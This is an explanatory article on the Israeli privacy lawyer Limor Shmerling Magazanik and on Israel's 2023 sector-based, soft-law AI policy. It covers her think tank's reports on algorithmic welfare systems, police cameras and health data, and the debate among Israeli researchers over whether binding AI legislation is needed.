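# Limor Shmerling Magazanik and Israel's sector-based, soft-law approach to AI regulation

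## From privacy regulator to technology policy institute, up to 2022

Limor Shmerling Magazanik is an Israeli lawyer who has worked on data protection and technology policy at Israel's privacy regulator, a Tel Aviv think tank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. During the same years, Israel was deciding how to govern artificial intelligence. In a December 2023 policy, the government chose to leave AI to the regulators that already oversee fields such as banking, health and transport, and to rely on voluntary principles instead of a general AI law. As in data protection, this choice raises questions about who should write the rules, how many uses one rule should cover, and whether anyone can enforce it.

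Shmerling Magazanik spent a decade at the Privacy Protection Authority, the data protection regulator within Israel's Ministry of Justice. She was director of licensing and inspection and later director of strategic alliances. According to her Israel Tech Policy Institute staff profile, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, she was responsible for enforcing data protection law against all private and public bodies in Israel, as well as the laws on digital signatures and credit data. She also represented the authority in joint enforcement work with other agencies, testified before parliamentary committees and sat on the committee overseeing Israel's biometric identity card project.

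Shmerling Magazanik moved to the think tank in November 2018, as the Future of Privacy Forum announced in *Limor Shmerling Magazanik Joins Israel Tech Policy Institute as Managing Director* (2018). The Forum is an American non-profit, and the Israel Tech Policy Institute, founded that year, is its Israeli arm. As managing director, she set the institute's policy agenda and dealt with regulators, companies and academics. In the announcement she said that Israel could lead in "developing technologies that enhance privacy protection".

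### Four regulatory terms

*Sector-based regulation* means that each existing regulator sets the AI rules for its own field. A banking supervisor would deal with software that scores loan applicants, and a health ministry with software that reads scans. These bodies know their fields and already have legal powers, but their rules can diverge, and some uses of AI may fall under no regulator. Sector rules can be binding. In January 2020, for example, the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote to the Ministry of Health about draft regulations on research with digital patient records (*Patient Rights Regulations Memorandum*, 2020).

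A *horizontal law* is a single statute that governs AI in every sector, such as the European Union's AI Act. Israel's Protection of Privacy Law, which Shmerling Magazanik had spent ten years enforcing, is similarly broad but covers personal data. For AI, however, the Israeli government's draft policy already advised against horizontal legislation, according to law.co.il's *Israel Innovation Authority Publishes Draft Policy for Regulation and Ethics*.

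*Soft law* covers guidance, standards and ethics principles that no one is legally bound to follow. Officials can write and revise it quickly, but a regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring it, and someone harmed by an AI system normally cannot use it as grounds to sue. It can still gain force indirectly, for instance when a government agency writes a standard into a contract with a supplier.

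Under a *risk-based approach*, rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Software that reports a clinic's opening hours would face far fewer demands than software that decides on a disability benefit. Both horizontal and sector-based regulation can be risk-based. The EU's AI Act is horizontal and risk-based, whereas the Israeli policy of 2023, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, combines a risk-based approach with sector-based regulation and "soft" tools.

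### The 2020 report on welfare services

The institute's most detailed work on AI from this period concerns the state's use of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Tamir, 2020), a Hebrew report published that December with the public-service body Joint-Elka, covers algorithmic decision-making systems in welfare, meaning software that supports or replaces a human in deciding about a person. The named author is Sivan Tamir, a senior researcher at the institute who specialises in law and bioethics. The credits list Shmerling Magazanik as a contributor to the writing but don't mark which passages are hers, so the positions below are attributed to the report rather than to her. According to its opening pages, the institute's American parent is supported by more than 200 multinational companies, along with public and private research foundations.

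Tamir identifies two main areas where agencies use such systems. In welfare benefits, agencies use them to determine who is entitled to a payment and to detect fraud. To protect children and other people at risk, agencies use them to find families where abuse may be occurring, so that social workers can intervene early, and to keep vulnerable young people from exploitation or crime. By 2019, one in three local councils in Britain was using algorithmic systems in welfare services.

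Tamir applies risk-based reasoning to welfare services. In his account, the danger a system poses depends partly on whether it advises an official or decides alone, and whether it searches for people who have not asked for help, which intrudes further on their autonomy than a tool that responds to a need. Human involvement matters more in decisions about welfare clients because they are a vulnerable group, and still more when the clients are children.

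The foreign cases are mostly failures:

- **Britain.** Several councils stopped using systems that processed benefit claims, looked for child abuse or allocated school places. Officials could not understand how the systems worked, residents found the decisions hard to challenge, and low-risk claims marked as high-risk led to unjustified delays in payment. Tamir counts the London borough of Hillingdon as a success. It combined data from police, schools, health services and other sources to locate areas where young people were at high risk, and sent support services there.
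- **Denmark.** A system for profiling unemployed people drew criticism because the government did not disclose which data it used or how much weight each item carried. The municipality of Gladsaxe tried to find vulnerable children by giving families points: 500 for unemployment, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment and 3,000 for mental illness. The plan went on hold after public criticism and questions about its legal basis under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.
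- **United States.** Illinois used a tool that gave 4,100 children a probability of 90 per cent or more of injury or death, yet it missed children who did die after repeated abuse investigations. The state abandoned it. In Arkansas, software replaced nurses' visits in setting hours of home care for people with disabilities. One of its outputs was that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems. Many people lost hours of care they needed, and some went for long periods without food or medicine. A federal court ordered the state to stop, after officials admitted that they could not explain the system.

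Tamir concludes that experience is still limited and expects the benefits to grow as agencies learn from their mistakes. The cases lend little support to that expectation. Hillingdon is the one clear success, but the report describes only the system's purpose and gives no figures on its results. How the other trials ended is also relevant to the choice between soft and binding rules. Some agencies withdrew their systems voluntarily, but in Arkansas it took a lawsuit, and in Gladsaxe the need for a legal basis was part of the reason.

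The benefits Tamir lists include faster service, support fitted to a person's circumstances, earlier detection of danger and less routine work for social workers. Using the same software could also reduce arbitrary differences in how municipalities treat similar cases. The gains should be greatest where the task is repetitive and the rules leave little or no room for judgment. Tamir also lists objectivity and, with it, greater public trust, but the report later sets out the criticism of both.

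That criticism starts with the training data, which carries over discrimination from past decisions. Removing a sensitive attribute may not help, since a person's neighbourhood can stand in for ethnic origin. It can also create new unfairness. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool for predicting reoffending that ignores sex may score women as more dangerous than they are. Tamir concedes that human officials may be no less biased, and calls for empirical research comparing them with automated systems. However, one flawed system can affect an entire population, while a biased official affects one case at a time.

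The legal difficulties arise because the systems are opaque. People have a right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal, but these rights are of little use if nobody can explain the decision. Opacity also makes damage harder to prove. When a private company built the software and an agency runs it, each may blame the other, leaving what Tamir calls an accountability gap. According to the report, governments cannot exempt themselves from responsibility for systems they use, even when they do not fully understand them. The report also notes that Israel might adopt the GDPR's right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, as part of its effort to keep the EU's recognition of its data protection law.

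Some of the opacity is avoidable. Developers told a British government committee, cited by Tamir, that they could make their products easier to explain but that public buyers rarely asked them to. The more a decision affects a person's rights, the fuller the explanation should be, so a decision on entitlement requires more explanation than one about internal workflow.

The recommendations follow the life of a system, from general preparation to its use. Some take the form of requirements or rest on a legal right, and others describe good practice:

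| Stage | Requirements, or steps tied to a right | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| General | Seek ways to clean biased data and diversify the teams that build and run systems | Train staff; classify which systems may decide and which may only advise; adopt procurement guidelines |
| Before adoption | Weigh costs and errors against the human alternative; justify the effect on clients as proportionate | Have outside experts hunt for bias, or use an existing fairness toolkit |
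| Design | Offer a non-digital alternative to any service that citizens use directly | Develop in-house; consult social workers and clients; consider a written report in place of a risk score |
| In use | Keep a human involved; create an appeal procedure and tell people about it | Monitor the system and evaluate its performance |

Under the strictest of these, an agency should not adopt a system at all if it has no clear benefit to the public, or if its harm to individual rights is unnecessary or disproportionate. This is in some tension with the English abstract, the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which refers to the "inevitability" of AI in government services.

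The recommendations include no new statute, no regulator to enforce them and no penalties. Any binding force they have comes from law that already applied to public bodies: the administrative-law duties of reasonableness, proportionality and equal treatment, and the Protection of Privacy Law, which requires stronger security for sensitive data. Beyond those duties, a welfare client would depend on each agency's willingness to follow the advice. Tamir does, however, describe the AI ethics principles then coming from the OECD, governments and companies such as Google and Microsoft as partly self-regulation and as a basis for wider regulation later.

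### Police cameras and the case for specific legislation

Eight months later the institute addressed a use of AI for which it did want detailed legislation. In July 2021 the government published a draft bill to authorise police use of "special photography systems", meaning cameras that read number plates or recognise faces. The bill would also have let the minister of internal security approve other kinds of system without publishing them.

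The institute's response of 2 August 2021, summarised in *ITPI Comments on the draft bill to authorize law enforcement's use*, opposed a single framework for all such cameras. It argued that the technologies differ in reliability and risk, so each should be examined and regulated separately. Before introducing any new system, the state should assess how much damage it could cause and how likely that damage is, and go ahead only if both are proportionate to the benefit for law enforcement. The institute also asked for a prior court order, a duty to delete accumulated data and a bar on using the footage as the only evidence in a case. It cited the United States, where face recognition had been less accurate for minorities and police had misidentified suspects.

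Rivki Dvash, a senior fellow, wrote this position. Shmerling Magazanik headed the institute at the time, but is not credited in the summary with any of the text. The position is narrower than sector-based regulation, since it would set separate rules for the same police force's use of two technologies. It is also far from soft law, because court orders and limits on evidence must be binding to have any effect.

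Other bodies were harsher. In *Biometric and Facial Recognition Bill*, an opinion for the Israel Democracy Institute, Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane called the draft "abusive and disproportionate". The Privacy Protection Authority, Shmerling Magazanik's former employer, disapproved of police face recognition itself, as Ravia and Hammer of the law firm Pearl Cohen reported. The authority warned that people who believe they are under constant watch may stop exercising their civil rights. In September 2023, a ministerial committee nevertheless approved a government bill on biometric cameras in public spaces, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli Legislation Committee Endorses a Bill for Facial Recognition Cameras* (2023).

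### Health data and the move to the OECD

Shmerling Magazanik's most clearly attributed work is on health data. She edited the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Using Health Data for Research* (2021), a survey of how eight countries regulate the reuse of patient records. When presenting the survey, the institute named several possible safeguards, including ethics board review, removal of identifying details, controls on data leaving the country, and administrative, technical and contractual measures. Some of these can be legal duties and others are matters of contract or professional practice, so the survey is not purely about either binding or soft law. In the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Shmerling Magazanik listed the points still in tension, among them collaboration between public and private bodies and the definition of "public interest".

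She also drafted the OECD's *Supporting Health Innovation with Fair Information Practice Principles* (2022), based on expert contributions to a January 2021 workshop that the OECD held with Israel's Ministry of Health and the institute. Its main relevance to regulation is in cross-border data sharing. Only half of the countries in an OECD survey would approve sharing de-identified national health datasets with a university, non-profit or government body abroad. The institute's summary concluded that health research needs regulatory frameworks that work together across countries. Rules that one ministry writes for its own sector do not provide this by themselves.

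In *Health Sector Innovation Through Data Sharing*, Shmerling Magazanik and Schwartz (2023) judged American privacy laws such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, to be generally more limited in scope than Israel's. HIPAA is a sector law that binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors but leaves out many other companies that hold health information.

By then Shmerling Magazanik had left the institute, whose profile gives her term as 2018 to 2022 and announces a visiting post at Duke University. Her move to the OECD can only be dated to between 2022 and May 2025. Her page on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists her as an OECD policy analyst and records a talk in Tel Aviv on 5 December 2022, but does not state which post she held that day. A conference page for a session on 13 May 2025 describes her as a senior policy analyst at the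 OECD. She drafted the workshop report while she was still managing director of the institute.

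## How Israel's 2023 AI policy works

### From Decision 212 to publication

On 1 August 2021, the Israeli government's Decision 212 put the minister of innovation, science and technology in charge of civilian AI policy, including regulation, data, ethics, international cooperation and the use of AI in public services. According to the English version, *Government Resolution No. 212* (Government of Israel, 2023), the minister had to draw up a national plan that took account of internationally accepted principles, such as the OECD AI Principles. A team from several ministries had 180 days to make recommendations.

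The decision allotted up to 550 million shekels (about $146 million) for 2021–2023 to the first phase of an AI programme that included training researchers, building a national supercomputing centre and improving language software for Hebrew and Arabic. The programme also included a favourable regulatory environment, but with no separate funding. It came from the Telem forum, a voluntary framework in which ministries and research funders pool resources for large research infrastructure (State Comptroller of Israel, 2024). According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, a report by the forum had recommended 5.26 billion shekels, and an expert initiative led by Tel Aviv University had recommended 10 billion over five years.

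Orit Farkash-Hacohen, Israel's Minister of Innovation, Science and Technology, published a draft policy for public comment in autumn 2022. It is dated 30 October, although the ministry's later English summary gives the publication date as 17 November. The draft, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022), or "Policy on Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel", consists of a short statement by the minister and a long annex by officials of her ministry and the Ministry of Justice. Farkash-Hacohen wrote that there was no place at that stage for a horizontal law on AI, but that this might change as the field matured and its implications became clearer.

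A new government continued this approach. In Decision 173 of 24 February 2023, *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (Government of Israel, 2023), it approved up to 500 million shekels for 2023–2026 for research, industry and AI in public services. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) launched this second phase in September 2024, with an end date of 2027. In the same decision, ministers ordered the creation of the knowledge centre, with legal support from the Ministry of Justice, but did not specify a sum for it.

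Farkash-Hacohen's successor, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the final policy on 13 December 2023, and the ministry announced it four days later. It kept the draft's principles and made some additions, according to the law firm AYR's client note, *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023). Akunis promised to seek a government decision directing regulators to follow the policy, according to the ministry's announcement in Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The government had not approved one when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its overview. Without one, the policy rested on the endorsement of a single minister, who had no authority over regulators such as the banking supervisor at the Bank of Israel.

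### Why the ministry did not propose a horizontal law

In the annex to the 2022 draft, the officials accept that a single law could help to avoid the conflicts and gaps that separate sector rules may create. The ministry nevertheless gave four reasons against a horizontal law at that stage:

- People use AI for very different purposes, and a general rule would not suit all of them.
- Even under a horizontal law, the state would probably have to deal with each use and sector separately.
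- Legislation takes a long time. The finished law might no longer meet the original need, and it would fix in place rules written for an earlier state of the technology.
- Israel should first learn more about how companies develop and use AI.

The last two reasons are about timing and should weaken as officials gain experience and the technology settles. AI's uses will remain varied, but this is a stronger argument against detailed uniform rules than against a law that sets a few common duties. In the 2023 policy, the ministry says the government should periodically reassess the need for horizontal legislation, including for problems that sectors share. The English summary does not specify how often to do this or how to determine when a law would become necessary.

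The officials also considered trade. Israel is a small market, and its companies build largely for customers abroad. Rules unique to Israel could keep foreign AI products out, while rules in line with those abroad would help Israeli companies export. When the policy came out, Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, likewise favored acting gradually and in line with other countries, to avoid depriving Israelis of new services or limiting local industry. These are good reasons to avoid an unusual law, but they don't favor a sectoral law over a horizontal one. In 2022 Britain preferred sector-based regulation while the EU was drafting its AI Act, and the officials foresaw that Israel might have to choose between accepted approaches.

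The earlier expert advice cited in the annex was divided. Tel Aviv University researchers who studied AI in finance for the Ministry of Justice advised against uniform principles for all fields of law at that stage, but wanted one government body to coordinate the regulators. In 2019, a subcommittee led by Karine Nahon had proposed legislation for higher-risk uses, technical standards for medium-risk uses and no legal restrictions on low-risk uses.

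### What the policy asks of regulators and companies

The policy covers only the private sector. The ministry considers parts of it suitable for public bodies, but the government is developing a separate policy for them. The 2023 policy therefore does not cover the welfare systems in Tamir's 2020 report or the police cameras that the institute wanted to restrict by law.

The ministry names seven problems for regulators to consider. It calls them "challenges" because it wants regulators to weigh the benefits of AI as well as the risks. The English summary, in ETO AGORA's copy, describes them as follows:

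| Challenge | Risk | What a regulator must also consider |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Biased data, or a stand-in such as a postcode, leads to unequal treatment on a large scale | Developers can also design AI to reduce existing discrimination |
| Human oversight | Errors and harmful decisions go unnoticed | Much of AI's value comes from automation, so a human check is not always possible or desirable |
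| Explainability | Nobody can detect or understand an arbitrary decision | Explanations can be costly, technically difficult or a threat to trade secrets |
| Disclosure | People do not know that they are dealing with AI, or a company hides it | Vulnerable people and those with few digital skills are the least likely to notice |
| Reliability and safety | Systems fail, or attackers tamper with them | Developers usually have their own reasons to prevent this |
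| Accountability | It is unclear who answers for harm | Liability law assumes that a person acted, and AI systems act with some autonomy |
| Privacy | Developers train systems on personal data collected for another purpose | Training needs large amounts of old data, while privacy law limits how long companies may keep it |

Six rules tell regulators how to respond:

- Regulate by sector, where there is a concrete need, and in line with a common government policy.
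- Stay consistent with leading countries and international organisations as far as possible.
- Fit each rule to the risk of the particular use, taking its benefits and existing safeguards into account.
- Proceed in steps, and use pilots and regulatory sandboxes.
- Prefer soft law where possible, including standards, voluntary recommendations and self-regulation.
- Involve industry, especially small companies, as well as academics, civil society and the public.

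The annex to the draft contrasts software that recommends a film with software that makes a medical diagnosis or a credit decision. The regulator should consider whether a company's own risk management deals adequately with the danger, and has more reason to intervene when the possible harm to rights or public interests is greater. For low-risk uses, a recommendation may be enough. Cahane pointed out in a commentary on the draft that the ministry, unlike the EU in its draft law, did not prohibit any uses of AI.

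The preference for soft law has a similar limit. Companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and the prospect of binding rules gives them a reason to take their own rules seriously. But the officials warned that self-regulation might protect rights too weakly, go unenforced, or let large companies set standards that keep smaller rivals out. They advised more caution with soft tools as the risks increase. On this reasoning, a regulator starts with soft law, but serious risks can justify binding rules within a sector.

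Regulating in steps is meant to help with a timing problem. A new technology is easiest to regulate while few people use it, but its harms may not yet be visible. By the time they are, the market may have settled and become harder to change. In a sandbox, the regulator relaxes or adapts existing rules for a limited trial. It can then observe the product in use before writing permanent rules, and the company avoids requirements that turn out to be unnecessary.

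### The ethics principles and the OECD

The policy also contains six ethics principles for anyone who develops or uses AI, and for the regulators who write rules about it:

1. AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
2. It should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, especially human dignity and privacy.
3. Developers and users should take account of the risk of discrimination, and of AI's potential to promote equality.
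4. In appropriate cases, people should know that they are dealing with AI or that it plays a part in a decision about them, and should receive an explanation they can understand.
5. Systems should be reliable, secure and safe throughout their life.
6. Developers, operators and users should answer for the proper working of their systems and for following the other principles.

The ministry took its principles from the OECD AI Principles "with some adjustments". The OECD includes equality and non-discrimination in a broader principle on human rights and fairness, one of its five, while the ministry made them a separate principle. The ministry also added Israeli leadership to the OECD's principle on growth, making a general aim partly national.

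The difference in the fourth principle could matter more to individuals. The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to have enough information to challenge the result. The Israeli summary provides for notice and explanation but does not mention challenging the result. It also lists intellectual property among the reasons that may limit an explanation. The corresponding principle in the 2022 draft mentioned only the effect on the person and the available technology.

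None of the six principles binds a company or a regulator. The ministry also says they should not be used to interpret the law, a restriction meant to prevent one way that soft law can indirectly gain legal force.

### The three tiers

IAPP's *Proactive caution* describes the structure as three tiers, with the existing regulators at the base, the knowledge centre in the middle and a steering committee at the top. Although the regulators are at the bottom, only they have the power to enforce rules.

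| Tier | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | Decide whether their sector needs AI rules, write them and enforce them under the powers they already have | Claim new powers on the basis of the policy |
| Knowledge centre | Advise regulators and the government, coordinate their work, help map uses of AI, publish tools, monitor the policy and represent Israel abroad | Decide for a regulator or enforce a rule |
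| Steering committee | Recommend a national strategy to the minister, review the policy and advise on the centre's annual work plan | Issue binding instructions |

The director general of the innovation ministry chairs the committee. Its other members are the head of the knowledge centre, the deputy attorney general for economic law, the finance ministry's budget commissioner, and the heads of the Privacy Protection Authority (Shmerling Magazanik's former employer), the Regulatory Authority, the National Digital Directorate and the Innovation Authority. The committee includes no supervisors of single sectors such as banking or health, who would meet in a separate forum of regulators.

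The policy requires sector rules to follow a uniform government line, but nobody in this structure can impose that line. If two regulators adopted conflicting rules, the knowledge centre could point out the conflict and propose a solution, but each regulator could refuse to change its rule.

### An illustration: a bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default. The bank uses this score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. It refuses one applicant without telling her that a model scored her or why she scored badly.

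Several bodies of law already apply. The Banking Supervision Department at the Bank of Israel regulates how banks assess credit risk and treat borrowers, and an anti-discrimination law bars lenders from considering certain characteristics. *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025) ("Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector"), the final report of Israel's inter-ministerial team on the subject, describes both.

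The Privacy Protection Authority oversees the personal data. A company that collected data for one purpose needs new consent or another legal basis to use it for a different one, so the bank might not be allowed to train its model on old customer files. In 2022 the authority took the position that the legal duty to inform people when collecting their data applies when an AI system collects the data or will use it.

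Under the 2023 policy, the banking supervisor should find out which banks use such models and what risks the models pose, then judge whether existing rules are enough. If not, it should look at what other countries do, consult banks and the public, and consider soft tools before binding ones. If the applicant had gone to a non-bank lender, the supervisor would have been the Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority. The knowledge centre could encourage the two supervisors to treat the same model alike.

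The bank has ignored the fourth ethics principle, on notice and explanation. That alone has no legal consequence, because the principle is soft law. But if the same conduct also broke a binding rule, the responsible authority could use its ordinary powers, whether or not AI was involved. The bank might, for instance, have failed to give a notice that privacy law requires or used a characteristic that the anti-discrimination law excludes.

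The supervisor can also turn part of a voluntary principle into a binding rule without an AI statute. In August 2024 it issued Directive 369 on the risks of models, including those that use AI. In managing these risks, banks must pay attention to bias, their ability to explain results, and disclosure that preserves people's rights to receive information and contest an outcome. The directive follows rules of American bank regulators, in keeping with the policy's preference for international consistency.

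Even so, the applicant might not get a full personal explanation. The inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector opposed requiring one for every decision that involves AI. It saw a stronger case for explaining a refused loan than an approved one, but would sometimes accept a partial explanation or a substitute, such as close checks on the model's results or an alternative service without AI.

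## The institute's assessment and the dispute over binding law

Shmerling Magazanik has made no known public statement on either the 2022 draft or the 2023 policy. The nearest thing to one was a breakfast talk at the London office of the law firm Goodwin on 26 July 2022, three months before the draft came out. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Roundtable with Limor Shmerling Magazanik Hosted by Goodwin* (2022), she was to present Israeli legislation meant to encourage innovation while protecting human rights, and compare it with other countries' approaches. The announced focus was health and financial technology, not AI policy.

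The Israel Tech Policy Institute assessed the final policy in *Israel's New AI Policy: A Primer*. The primer dates from the last days of 2023 or the first half of 2024, since it cites a government decision of 22 December 2023 and comes before the recap of a 26 June 2024 conference in the institute's list of posts. Rivki Dvash, who also wrote the institute's position on police cameras, very probably wrote it. FPF-Israel (2024) credits her with all its reviews of that year, including a Hebrew one on the same policy with much the same introduction. She was once temporary head of the Privacy Protection Authority, according to her institute profile. Shmerling Magazanik no longer led the institute when the primer appeared, so it is not evidence of her views.

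The institute accepts that flexible guidance has advantages in a field that changes as fast as AI. But it argues that such guidance works only if the government funds it, builds expertise and gives companies reasons to comply. It says the funding and staff were not yet in place. Even with both, it says, the arrangement "should not be a long term approach", because leading economies are adopting binding laws and Israel should eventually do the same. The institute also objects that the policy leaves out the public sector.

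Two groups of researchers had raised similar problems when the ministry consulted on the draft. Shwartz-Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022) submitted an opinion in Hebrew for the Israel Democracy Institute on 24 December 2022. Elad Gil and Tal Mimran wrote the response of the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy think tank, and the Federmann Center, a cyber security research centre at the Hebrew University. Both groups praised the draft as thorough professional work but thought that soft law and separate regulators would leave people underprotected. They proposed different remedies.

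### How long Israel can afford to wait

The institute's case for flexibility overlaps with the ministry's, which was that a law might be out of date by the time it passed. The institute adds that Israeli governments find it hard to pass innovative legislation quickly. They had been trying to reform the Protection of Privacy Law through narrow amendments since 2011, and a major reform passed only in August 2024. This helps explain why soft law appealed to the government, but it is also a reason not to delay, because if a law can take more than a decade, officials need to start drafting it well before the need becomes urgent.

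Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues accepted soft law as a temporary measure, provided that officials used the time to work out legal positions and write legislation. Otherwise, they warned, market forces and court rulings would determine the rules, and not necessarily well. They also thought the ministry was overstating the uncertainty. By the end of 2022, companies were already selling text and image generators, biometric identification, and medical and psychological aids, and the draft itself had identified many of the problems. They thought it was no longer enough to give regulators a general instruction to consider whether their rules needed changing.

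The ministry had also warned that rules unique to Israel could harm trade. *Israel's AI Policy*, a presentation by Sharir and Felber, officials of the education and justice ministries, lists heavy dependence on the technology sector among the country's challenges in regulating AI. The sector accounts for 18 per cent of GDP and half of all exports, according to the IAPP article *Proactive caution*.

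Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Exporters have to meet foreign standards, which are usually stricter than Israel's, so weak domestic rules mainly affect products for the home market and leave Israelis less protected than customers abroad. The researchers feared that Israel would become a "backyard" in which companies test tools that other countries forbid. They cited a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran, which associated new data protection laws in the EU and California with a move of clinical trials to countries with fewer protections. The study supports the fear only by analogy, because it concerns privacy law, and it does not show that the laws caused the move.

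Gil and Mimran were more sympathetic to waiting. They generally approved of the ministry's restraint, but wanted earlier rules where an AI system immediately and significantly affects human rights, or where later regulation might be unable to repair the damage. Their example is social media. American law gave platforms broad immunity for what users posted and left them free to filter it. The platforms then built automated moderation systems that affected the speech and privacy of billions of people. By the time lawmakers in Texas and the EU intervened, the companies were powerful and their practices hard to change.

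The comparison shows the harm late regulation can do, but it does not fit the Israeli case exactly, because a statute shielded the American platforms from liability. Israel's 2023 policy gives AI companies no such immunity, and existing law on privacy, discrimination and negligence still applies to them.

### Money, staff and the power to enforce

The institute argued that the policy lacked resources. The government had not yet allocated the money the knowledge centre was expected to need, and hiring had barely begun. In its decision of 22 December 2023, the government exempted the post of head of an AI division from the usual civil-service tender. The institute saw the exemption as a sign of the post's seniority but noted that it also allowed a political appointment. No call for applicants had followed.

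The institute's broader comparison of budgets is less persuasive. It noted that the Telem forum and the Tel Aviv University initiative had proposed more than ten times the sum in the government's latest decision, but the decision covers only one phase. A research summary by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, puts the budgets approved over two phases at about one billion shekels, which makes the proposals roughly five and ten times as large. A larger programme also might not have paid for people who could advise regulators.

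The IAPP article supports the institute on resources. The ministry's own team had stressed that the centre would need enough resources, but the article doubts that money would be available during a war. Existing regulators, including the health and education ministries, the banking supervisor and the consumer protection authority, would also need funds and new skills. According to the article, only the Privacy Protection Authority might already be able to write and enforce AI guidance for its field.

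The author also expected some regulators to avoid AI enforcement altogether because no statute specifically authorizes them to enforce such guidance. This concern applies more to the voluntary principles than to laws that regulators already administer. It is also weaker for the banking supervisor, which has broad powers over its sector, than for regulators with narrower powers or fewer technical staff.

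In the author's view, foreign customers would do more than the government to make Israeli companies adopt responsible practices, by requiring such practices in their contracts. The policy would probably have only a marginal effect. If so, exporters would already have the incentives the institute wanted. Companies that sell only in Israel would face little of this pressure, and their products affect the people whom Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues thought the law was neglecting.

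Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues also questioned whether voluntary principles could work where they conflict with profit. A company has its own reasons to make a product reliable, but less reason to look for discrimination in an opaque credit-scoring system, since customers are unlikely to discover it. The researchers pointed to face recognition. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM had voluntarily limited their business in it, which left the market open to Clearview AI, a smaller company whose product depends on the technology. By 2021, police in at least 24 countries had used Clearview's software.

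They found a related weakness in the plan for regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox offers companies less when there are few binding rules to relax. This objection is good for uses of AI that no regulator covers, but weaker in banking or medicine, where companies already face strict requirements and could benefit from a trial under lighter ones.

Gil and Mimran argued that the main problem was the centre's lack of binding powers, which more money would not solve. They called the draft's general rules a "menu" from which each regulator would choose differently. General-purpose AI systems, which are used across sectors for many tasks, might face conflicting rules or none, and a centre that could only advise and share information was unlikely to prevent this. After the consultation, the final policy expanded the centre's duties but still gave it no power to make decisions, so their objection still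 applied.

The Tachlith Institute response therefore proposed a national "regulator of regulators". This body would set binding policy for uses of AI that cross sectors, issue guidance on interpreting existing law, and review sector regulators' policy decisions when someone claimed to have been harmed by those decisions. The proposal was based on a 2018 draft law on cyber defence, which would have given a national body a similar role over sector regulators.

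Gil and Mimran also wanted every regulator to reason in the same way, using a method that the legal scholars Crootof and Ard published in 2021. Take a machine that diagnoses patients from medical images:

1. The regulator identifies what is legally uncertain. It may be unclear whether the rules for medical equipment cover the machine, whether applying them would serve their purpose, or whether the health ministry has the authority and skill to answer.
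2. The regulator chooses an initial response. Usually it permits the technology while it learns more, but it can restrict or ban it at once if the known risk is serious.
3. The regulator settles the matter by extending existing law, writing new rules or creating a new regulatory system.

The method would make regulators' reasoning easier to compare, but two regulators could still disagree about when a risk is serious enough for a ban. Unlike the ministry's knowledge centre, Gil and Mimran's national regulator could settle such a disagreement.

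### The gap in the public sector

The institute objects that the policy applies only to private bodies, even though government use of AI can have far-reaching consequences, which it had documented in its 2020 report on welfare services. It acknowledged that a separate government committee was working on recommendations for public bodies, so its objection is to the gap in the meantime.

Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues argued that the public and private sectors are too closely connected to treat separately. Public bodies buy software from private companies, and the standards they set in tenders spread to the rest of the market. Government offices also use products developed for private customers. Separate policies would probably overlap or conflict. A common core of duties would reduce that risk, although public bodies would still need some rules of their own, because people cannot choose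 another provider to avoid their decisions about benefits, taxes and criminal justice.

The split also limits how far the policy could protect people even if it were binding. The researchers wanted Israel to adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU's draft AI law, and singled out those on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on social scoring by or for public authorities, which rates how trustworthy people are. They would have allowed exceptions only for national security, and only where security agencies' use was necessary and proportionate. Both prohibitions apply mainly to the state, which the 2023 policy does not cover.

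They were also wary of the security exception, because a broad exemption for security agencies could let prohibited AI systems pass into civilian use. The Israeli government had already used counter-terrorism surveillance tools for a civilian purpose during the coronavirus pandemic.

### What kind of law, and who should lead

The critics agree that the draft's approach needed strengthening, but not on whether Israel should have a horizontal law.

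| Position | Horizontal law | Central body |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy | Not now; reassess periodically | Advisory knowledge centre |
| Israel Tech Policy Institute | Legislation in time, of no specified kind | The same centre, properly funded |
| Tachlith Institute | No | National regulator with binding powers |
| Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues | Yes, together with sector rules | Ministry of Justice leads the legislation |
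| IAPP article | No recommendation | Doubts that the centre will get enough money |

Gil and Mimran rejected a horizontal law because they thought it would seriously hold back local industry. Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues instead expected clear rules to encourage investment, because companies would know what they may build. Neither side gave figures for Israel. They may also disagree less than they appear to, because the Tachlith proposal would presumably need legislation too. Its national regulator could overrule other regulators, and the cyber defence model for that regulator required a statute. The legislation would cover the powers of government bodies rather than the duties of every AI company.

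The horizontal law that Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues had in mind would go much further. They listed measures it could impose, including a register of all AI systems whatever their risk, a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, labels on AI-generated text and images, and bans on some uses. They would also add sector rules like those in the United States, where New York City requires independent bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. These American rules are binding, so a country can reject a horizontal law without relying on soft law.

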